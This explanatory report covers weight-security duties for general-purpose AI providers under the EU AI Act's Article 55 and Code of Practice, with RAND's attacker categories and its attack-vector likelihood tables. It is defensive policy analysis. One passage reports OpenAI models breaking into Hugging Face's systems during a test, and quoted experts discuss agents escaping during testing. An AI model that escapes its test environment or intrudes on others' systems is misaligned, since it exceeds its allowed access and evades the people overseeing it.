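# Securing the weights and infrastructure of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

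## What model weights are and why the law protects them

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and has taken effect in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many kinds of tasks, including writing, translation and programming. A model's "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk", to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Obligations for model providers have applied since August 2025, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

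The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that contains much of the practical detail. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary guide to duties that the Act words rather vaguely. Providers that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act.

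### Weights, checkpoints and the machines that hold them

A general-purpose model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Weights are also called "parameters", though strictly that term includes some other learned numbers. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. The result is a very long list of numbers that contains nearly everything the developer gained from training.

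The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. That is large compared with office files but still fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Developers keep more than one copy of a model's weights. A hardware fault during a long training run could wipe out weeks of work, so engineers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A late checkpoint may be worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. One from before the safety training could be more convenient, since it has no trained refusals to remove. Serving the model to customers, also called "inference", creates more copies, because it means loading the weights onto chips in a data centre and running each customer's request through them. A popular model needs many machines for this, all reachable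 from the internet in some way.

So the infrastructure that a provider has to protect is wider than a vault with a file in it:

- Data centres hold the chips on which the model trains and runs. Some developers own theirs and others rent.
- Cloud accounts hold stored checkpoints, and anyone with the right credentials can read them from anywhere.
- Code repositories hold the software for training and serving, along with the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network into which the weights fit.
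- Staff machines may hold no weights at all, but their owners' log-ins can open the other systems.

The US research organisation RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to gain access to model weights and sorted them into nine groups. Much of the later work on weight security builds on this study. The methods include ordinary hacking, finding a forgotten copy on a less secure server, exploiting a supplier's access, bribing an employee and walking into the building.

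RAND gives two reasons for focusing on the weights, although the code and data are also valuable. First, someone who steals the weights needs only knowledge of the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, whereas someone trying to reproduce them needs the chips, data and expertise to train the model. Second, weights are easier to protect. The files are large, and most staff who use them never need to read a whole file, so a developer has a realistic chance of keeping them inside the company. An architecture is simple enough for an engineer to remember after leaving, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so others can obtain it too.

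### Using a model and holding it

Most people who use a leading model don't have access to its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the provider's servers send back answers. This arrangement lets the provider screen requests and answers with separate filters, keep logs, and slow a suspicious customer's requests or close the account.

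Providers do use these powers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases included a Russia-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and Anthropic said it had disrupted each operation, as CyberScoop reported. The report covers only the cases Anthropic noticed, and the number it missed is unknown. But if the same people had been running Claude on their own computers, Anthropic would have had no logs to examine and no accounts to close.

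Anyone who has a copy of the weights can use the model outside the provider's control. The provider's filters and logs are separate software on its own servers, so they are not copied with the weights. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but the holder can undo them by training the model further on examples of the behaviour the developer had trained it to avoid. Bengio and colleagues add that a provider can fix a fault in a hosted model for every user at once but cannot do the same for copies held by others. No one can recall those copies either, because even if a hosting site deletes the file, a person who has already downloaded it can upload it elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk after a release as irreversible.

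Some developers accept these consequences and publish their weights deliberately (open-weight release). A developer whose weights are stolen loses that choice, probably for its most capable models, since closed models are on average more capable than open ones.

The distinction between using a model and holding its weights is not completely sharp. A customer can reproduce some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI warned that AI companies based in China were doing this to leading American models.

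Running a stolen model also costs money. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a scenario in which training budgets stop growing while the computing power spent on each answer rises a hundredfold. Stolen weights would then save the thief a training bill that shrinks about fourfold a year, but the thief would still have to pay for all the computing needed to run the model. This would matter to a thief who wants to run a rival service for millions of customers, but much less to one who needs only a few answers to help with a single cyberattack or pathogen. RAND estimated in 2024 that generating roughly 750 words cost under half a US cent. Newer models that reason at length can use far more computing per answer, but a criminal group, let alone a state, could afford even a large multiple of that price.

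### Why commercial interest may not be enough

Developers had commercial reasons to guard their weights long before the Act. The weights are the end product of their investment, and a theft could wipe out years of technical lead, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. One might therefore ask what a legal duty adds to this incentive.

The usual argument for requiring developers to protect model weights is that much of the loss from a theft would fall on other people. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and pass it on to anyone. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists faster cyberattacks and novel pandemics as possible results if malicious actors obtained the most capable models. Nobody has observed harm on that scale from stolen weights, so this part of the argument rests on what the models can do and on judgements about who would want them.

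Economists call a cost of this kind an externality, and *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) puts it in a simple form. Let *p* be the probability of a breach, *L* the loss to the firm, and *e* the loss to outsiders as a multiple of *L*. The expected damage to society is then

(1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*,

while the firm, looking after its own accounts, counts only *p* × *L*. The paper is about companies that deploy AI agents, and it does not deal with weight theft, but the arithmetic carries over. Suppose that outsiders lose four times what the developer loses. A developer that stops spending on security when the last euro saves it exactly one euro is stopping at a point where that euro saves society five. The figure of four is only for illustration. Any value above zero gives too little security, and the real value for weights is anybody's guess.

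A defender of the commercial view can reply that the company's own loss, *L*, is enormous here. If losing the weights could ruin the company, it will protect them very well regardless of the harm to outsiders, so the externality exists but hardly matters in practice.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the theft would hurt the developer. Miles Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a hack the public never hears about could harm users and national security without directly hurting the company. A foreign intelligence service that quietly uses a stolen model takes no customers from the developer, yet it may be the thief the public has most reason to fear. Second, the reply ignores the burden of security. Letting fewer employees reach the weights slows research, and a company that does this alone falls behind its rivals. In *Why Security Comes First*, Brundage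 concludes that companies have a disincentive to get far ahead of everyone else on security unless governments or the public press them. A rule that binds all rivals removes part of that disincentive.

Recent evidence suggests that commercial interest has made the leading firms only partly secure. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of the two companies. The reviews put both at or just below the third of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, which is enough to stop criminal gangs but not a capable state. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the companies could do much more and that governments should require it. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to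 its internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, the company had classed state attackers with novel chains of exploits as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and had added that no leading developer meets the standard needed to stop them.

A gap between current security and the top level could come from weak incentives or from the difficulty of the job. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years, and observe that private companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. Fining companies would not give them that intelligence. A separate RAND report describes four ways of governing the security of advanced AI, one of which is a form of self-regulation in which the state contributes standards, intelligence and technical expertise. The case for a binding duty is strongest for measures that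 a company could take now but puts off because they would slow its work, and weaker for defences that nobody yet knows how to build at a bearable cost.

### Leakage, release, access and theft

Recital 115 of the Act lists accidental leakage, unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft as risks, alongside cyberattacks and the circumvention of safety measures. (Recitals are explanatory passages at the front of an EU law that guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own.) The recital does not define these four terms, but in ordinary usage they differ in whether a copy of the weights leaves the provider's control and whether anyone intended it to.

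**Accidental leakage** happens when weights get out through error, for example when an engineer leaves a storage folder open to the internet or sends a checkpoint to the wrong partner. No attacker is involved at first, but many people may take the weights once they are exposed.

**Unauthorised release** is deliberate. Somebody who has legitimate access to the weights, such as an employee or a research partner, publishes them without permission.

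The best-known case falls between these two. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. By early March the files were circulating freely online. Meta had meant to share the weights with a limited group, so from its side this was a leak, while whoever first posted the files made an unauthorised release. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it couldn't reach copies that people had already saved. A year later, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing reports on LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. LLaMA was weak by the standards of 2026 and leaked before the Act existed, but a more capable model could leak in the same way.

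**Unauthorised access** means entering a system or using a model without permission, even if no one copies the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic shared its Mythos model with only a small group of large companies because it feared that hackers would use the model to find software flaws. A few unauthorised users still gained access, according to *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026). A provider can shut out such users once it finds them. Access to the systems that store the weights is more serious because the intruder may then be able to copy them.

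**Theft** means taking a copy of the weights without any right to it, whether over a network, on a drive or with an insider's help. The provider still has its copy, so nothing is visibly missing. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Ordinary criminals tend to sell or boast about what they take, so this is some evidence that they have not stolen any. It is weaker evidence about states, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public.

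## Working out whether the EU duty applies to a model

The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 applies to a company only if it is the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk and has placed that model on the EU market. Each of these conditions has its own legal test. Suppose a Canadian firm trains a language model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) and plans to sell access to the model through an API.

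### Is it a general-purpose model?

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of different tasks. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a test that a company can largely do on paper. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that the Commission presumes a model is general-purpose if it both took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the AI Office intends to apply the Act.

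The presumption can be wrong in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech, or only sets lyrics to music, is too narrow to count, however much computing went into it. A model below the computing threshold can still count if it is unusually versatile. The threshold is low. A model with about a billion parameters would typically cross it after training on a substantial data set, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Canadian firm's model writes, translates and programs, so it clearly qualifies.

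### Does it carry systemic risk?

Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. For the Canadian firm:

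6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24.

That is just under the threshold, but it leaves out the computing the firm spends on later training and on generating synthetic training data, which Recital 111 includes. If these add 2 × 10^24 operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

The firm can check its estimate against its hardware. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, the first stage of training should have taken about 26 days. If the logs record 40 days, the estimate has probably left something out.

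Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets well ahead, so the two weeks can start before training ends. According to Bird & Bird, the provider must also notify the Commission before placing the model on the market.

In its notification, the firm may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the computing used to train it. The firm bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capability or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark results and the number of business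 users. A firm can challenge a designation.

Designation matters because training compute is only a rough guide to danger. A company that distils a small model from a leading one might get strong abilities with far fewer operations than the threshold of 10^25. Conversely, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which CSET gave in July 2025 as examples of models above the threshold, are weak by the standards of late 2026. The threshold does not adjust for a model's age, although the Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one.

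### Who is the provider, and is the model on the market?

The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, so it does not matter that the firm is Canadian.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the Canadian model, that would be about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. A company that doesn't know the original figure can use a third of 10^25 operations instead.

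Very few companies that adapt a leading model will use that much computing. But the law firm blog post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes cases in which fine-tuning with a modest data set and far less than a third of the computing quickly had a material effect on what a model could do. The presumption is therefore not a safe harbour for a company whose small change has a large effect.

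The guidelines limit a modifier's duties to the modification. This works for documentation, where the modifier can add to the original provider's file. The limit is harder to apply to security, because the modified weights contain the original model's abilities together with the new ones, and the modifier can't secure only the part it added.

"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, for money or for free. The Canadian firm does this when it opens its API to European customers. Putting the model in an app or uploading the weights for download would also count. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system on the market also places the model on the market, even if it never offers the model separately.

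### What Article 55(1)(d) requires

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This short clause doesn't mention weights, attackers or technical standards. Recital 115 and Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice give more detail, but neither has the same legal force.

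| | Article 55(1)(d) | Recital 115 | Commitment 6 of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Guides interpretation | Voluntary |
| What to protect | The model and its physical infrastructure | The same, with weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as examples | The model and its physical infrastructure |
| Against what | Not stated | Leakage, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattack, unauthorised access, theft | Unauthorised release, unauthorised access, theft |
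| For how long | Not stated | The whole lifecycle, "if appropriate" | The whole lifecycle, until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them |

The Act doesn't say what the protection has to be "adequate" to. Article 55 is about systemic risk, which the Act defines by large-scale effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, and Recital 115 refers to controls "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". The measure is therefore probably the harm the public would suffer if the particular model were leaked or stolen, and defences that are adequate for a 2024 model could be inadequate for its successor. The duty is to protect the model adequately, so a provider with poor defences may be in breach even if nothing is stolen, and a theft doesn't by itself mean that the provider broke the law.

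The Act does not define **"physical infrastructure"**, but the term must at least include the servers and the buildings that house them. The clause does not limit it to equipment the provider owns, so a developer that rents chips from a cloud company still has the duty and will need contracts and inspections to fulfil it. Cloud accounts and code repositories are not very physical, but they come under protection of the model itself because an attacker can reach the weights through them.

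The phrase "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle" appears only in the recital. "If appropriate" is more naturally read as letting a provider do less at stages when little is at stake, for example with an early checkpoint that can barely form a sentence, than as making protection before release optional. Commitment 6 doesn't include this qualifier.

According to the recital, securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets "could" help to provide the protection, so the list is not a set of requirements. A provider that left its training data on an ordinary server would not break the law by that alone, though the AI Office might well ask why it had done so.

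### Models in testing and models kept in-house

Lawyers disagree most about models that a developer is still testing or uses only itself. This is a large gap for weight security, because the model most worth stealing is often one that no customer can use yet. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in May 2026 that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, during a test. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

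Several provisions favour the developers. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research or prototyping before that point from the definition of a general-purpose model. The definition of "provider" also poses a difficulty for the Commission, because it refers to someone who places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the law never envisaged agents escaping during tests.

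The Commission relies on the lifecycle wording. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*). In September 2026 the Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of that run until the model is retired (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). The Act gives this reading some support, since Article 55(1)(b) explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and a duty to notify before release would be odd if the Act did not apply to unreleased models at all.

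These positions are easier to reconcile when the developer plans to release the model. Suppose the Canadian firm finishes training in March and releases the model in Europe in June. In March the firm could still have cancelled the release, and Article 2(8) seemed to exclude its work. From June it is a provider, and the Commission dates its duties from the start of training. It is unsettled whether the AI Office could fine the firm for lax security in March. But anyone who copied the weights in March has much the same model that customers got in June, and security added in June can't undo that. A company that intends to release a model in Europe should therefore act as if the duty began with pre-training, whichever side is right about the law.

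A model that never leaves the company is a harder case. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, sets out arguments on both sides and finds one route to coverage more persuasive than the rest:

1. A model is of little use inside a company until engineers build it into a system with tools and permissions, such as a coding agent.
2. The Act covers a provider that puts an AI system into service "for own use in the Union", which could include making a coding agent available to staff in a European office.
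3. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service.

The main obstacle is recital 97, which exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption only in a footnote, and also cites the Commission's guidelines as treating use in "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Bird & Bird's fuller version of that example includes the recital's conditions, so internal use counts only if the processes are essential to providing a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the EU.

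Whether the duty applies may depend on what the company uses the model for. A model that summarises meetings for the legal department is probably exempt. One that writes much of the code for the company's next commercial product is easier to call essential. No court has yet decided where the line falls. A company with no staff or users in the EU could also argue that its internal use is not "in the Union".

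Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Both "sole" and "scientific" narrow the exemption. The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a definition from the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small-scale experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. A small model that researchers train to study deception would meet that definition, but a leading model that helps to build its successor probably would not. Pistillo concedes that the scale criterion fits AI badly, since some plainly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

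Bot Mutiny reports a middle position from an unnamed Commission official, who told Euronews in October 2026 that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Article 2(8) slightly supports this position, because its exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system, which hardly describes an escape. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service.

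The official's position works poorly for theft, whatever its merits for escaped agents. The theft of an unreleased model may have no visible effect on the EU market for months, if ever. If the Act became enforceable only after such an effect, the AI Office could act on weak security only after the weights had been stolen, too late for the duty to protect them to prevent the theft.

Other specialists are less certain than Scannell or the Commission. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs, but the power he described, to restrict or recall models, concerned those already on the EU market.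 *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal cases against the two companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Those cases may give the first official answer.

### How a provider can show that it complies

Under Article 55(2), a provider can demonstrate compliance through a code of practice, a harmonised standard, or other means that it can show to be adequate. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, which are technical standards, at the Commission's request. Following one would be the safest choice because it creates a legal presumption of compliance, as far as the standard covers the duty. But work on standards under the Act has concentrated on high-risk AI systems, and none for Article 55 seems to have appeared by December 2026, so in practice a provider chooses between the Code and its own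 means.

Article 55 attaches the "presumption of conformity" to harmonised standards, not to the Code, although CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offered it. The Code's objectives, reproduced in full in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory gains a recognised way to present its case, but the AI Office can still find the result inadequate.

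A provider that doesn't sign the Code of Practice has to show the Commission that its alternative means of compliance is adequate, and there is no agreed template for doing so. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

In Commitment 6, the part of the Code on security, signatories commit to enough protection that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable. They set the criteria for acceptable risk themselves under Commitment 4. Measure 6.1 requires them to set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that the protections should stop. Measure 6.2 requires protections that meet this goal, including those in Appendix 4.

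Appendix 4 pairs each objective with a named measure. For example, one objective is to account for every stored copy of the weights, and its measure is a secure internal register of all the devices and places that hold one. A signatory may replace a measure if its organisation or systems require a different one, but the replacement must achieve the same objective. A company that keeps all its weights in one cloud account might not need a separate register if the cloud service already produces a complete inventory and blocks copying anywhere else. Signatories may also phase in the protections as a model becomes more capable.

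This leaves the provider to decide which risks are acceptable, which attackers to plan for and when a substitute is good enough. If it chooses a modest goal, it can meet every objective in the appendix and still leave the weights vulnerable to a capable state. The binding test is still whether protection is "adequate" under Article 55, and the Commission, and eventually the courts, can disagree with the provider about that.

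### Which dates apply

The duty applies from 2 August 2025 to models placed on the EU market on or after that date. Providers of models placed on the market earlier have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under Article 111(3).

The later deadline can also cover new versions of an old model. The guidelines treat everything the original provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a 2026 update may still get the extra time if it builds on the run behind a model released before August 2025. A new pre-training run counts as a new model, so the extra time doesn't apply. Third parties that modify an old model don't seem to get the extra time either. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules should apply to a third party that significantly changes an old model after 2 August 2025, at least for the modified version, though it says questions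 are likely about how this will work in practice.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the consolidated text is dated 27 July 2026. The Commission's original proposal for the amendments, the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, mainly sought to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It did not change the 10^25 threshold, the duties in Article 55 or the August 2027 deadline. Parliament and the member states can change a proposal before they adopt it, so a provider whose case depends on exact wording should work from the consolidated text rather than the 2024 original. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) confirms that enforcement against model providers began on 2 August 2026, as planned.

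## Choosing which attackers to defend against

A signatory's security work starts with a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its protections should stop. Under Measure 6.1, the goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects. When setting the goal, the signatory must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

Measure 6.1 sets no minimum strength for any of these attackers. "Non-state" outsiders range from a teenage hobbyist to a criminal gang with a million dollars to spend, and a provider can choose which of them it plans for. The measure covers states only through the phrase "other expected threat actors". Even so, a provider with good reason to expect an attack by a foreign intelligence service would find it hard to justify leaving that service out of its plans.

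### The minimum that the drafters dropped

Earlier versions of the Code did contain a minimum. The first draft, of November 2024, asked only for security in proportion to the severity of the risk and the provider's size, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. After commenters asked for something more concrete, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, committed signatories to protecting unreleased weights against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, in line with the benchmark for SL3, the third level on RAND's scale. It also encouraged them to aim for SL4 or above if they expected states to try to steal the weights.

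The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) kept the minimum but reworded it as "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". RAND's benchmark is a list of measures, while its goal is a system that can probably stop crime groups and insiders. Under this wording, a provider could have used other measures that stopped the same attackers.

The final Code of July 2025 sets no minimum security level. In Zacherl's copy of the text, Measure 7.3 mentions the RAND study as an example of guidance that a provider can compare its protections with when it reports to the AI Office. The drafters may have worried that a fixed level would become outdated. RAND had also written that its levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

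The final Code also relaxed the timing of security measures. The December 2024 draft applied them to every copy of the weights from before training began, whereas Measure 6.2 lets a provider phase them in as the model's capabilities grow.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) still puts some pressure on providers to choose a demanding goal. Its signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced measure can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. But this standard applies to methods, so a provider can use excellent methods and still defend only against weak attackers.

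### Five categories of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study that defined the five levels, sorts attacks by the resources that go into them into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
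| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Extensive hacking infrastructure; an insider has far less money and skill but already has access |
| OC4: standard state operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | State help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
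| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades and expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

Each row describes an operation rather than an organisation. A leading cyber power can run more than a hundred standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. So a provider that expects a state to be interested in its weights must also estimate how much that state would spend to get them.

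State attacks can cost less than the budgets suggest, because the state already has hacking tools it can reuse. Ten million dollars for 100 people is $100,000 each for the year, which would barely cover salaries, let alone new tools. Nevo and colleagues point out that a way into a popular web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but an agency that has already paid for one can use it again for very little.

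SL3 covers both crime groups and insiders because robust defence against either takes a similar investment. The defences overlap only partly, so a provider that aims for SL3 has to pay for both sets.

### How likely each attack is to succeed

The study estimates how likely each kind of attacker is to succeed with each of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. It scores the likelihood from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives the highest score in each of the nine groups of vectors.

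| Category | Attack vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws the victim hasn't patched; known flaws without a full patch; a single unknown flaw; a large supply of unknown flaws | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | Deceiving staff; cracking passwords; using exposed log-ins; extending access already gained | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
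| Undermining access control | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; code flaws; secrets on which a protocol depends | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | Configuration errors; less secure copies; less secure ways to log in | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software; tampering with its supply chain; prompts that trigger code; model extraction; distillation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
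| Difficult access to data or networks | Reaching isolated networks; side channels, such as signals that equipment gives off; wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | Sensitive systems; planted devices; devices kept elsewhere; evading entry controls; defeating protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors who hold information | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
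| Human intelligence | Bribery; extortion; planted job candidates; leverage over the organisation; access the organisation itself approves | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Crime groups and insiders are far more dangerous than lone professionals. An opportunistic professional has at least a 40 percent chance of succeeding with five of the 38 attack vectors. The same is true of 19 vectors for the crime-and-insider category, 29 for a standard state operation and 36 for a top-priority one. Nine vectors, including planted job candidates, armed break-ins and side channels, get the lowest score for every attacker below the level of a state, although the study's text gives the number as eight. A provider that does not aim to defend against states can largely ignore these nine.

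The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, so they aren't estimates of the risk to a leading AI developer. An attack also counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. If a theft needs three successive steps and each has a 70 percent chance of success, the theft has about a 34 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

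Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. An attack with a 10 percent chance of success would get a score of 1, but ten independent attempts would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts on one company aren't fully independent, because a company that notices one intrusion will probably tighten its defences before the next.

The estimates come from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and six were national security officials. The researchers asked the experts for scores, showed them the tentative results, invited corrections and held workshops where they could debate in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are the researchers' estimates of the experts' central view, not averages.

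The researchers also looked for real cases and overruled any expert who called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. The scores are still structured expert judgement rather than measured success rates. The experts largely agreed about amateurs, professionals and crime groups, but much less about states. They mainly agreed that nobody could be sure about the AI-specific attacks. Nevo and colleagues think the scores may be too low, since states keep their best methods secret and new methods keep appearing. They add that a developer would have a much harder job than the scores imply if its own government spied or carried out physical operations at home.

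### What each security level adds

Each security level corresponds to one category of attacker and includes everything in the levels below it. The researchers generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the matching attacker had more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with the attack that defence counters. They then adjusted the lists with the experts.

| Level | Whom it should stop | What it adds |
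|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security: multi-factor log-in, access logs, software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Good practice everywhere without gaps; weights only on servers; monitoring of copies; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime groups and insiders | Interfaces that make copying weights difficult; stringent approval for sensitive access; an insider-threat programme; attack tests by an elite outside team; two independent layers of security |
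| SL4 | Most standard state operations | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outflow; confidential computing, which keeps weights hidden while in use; staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies; vetting of investors; four layers |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware; only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers; eight layers |

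The SL2 benchmark leaves out insiders, which the study calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Measure 6.1 requires a signatory to name insiders, so it could not adopt SL2 unchanged as its Security Goal. The measure therefore keeps part of the dropped minimum. But a signatory could still plan for a careless contractor and not for a senior researcher who intends to sell the weights.

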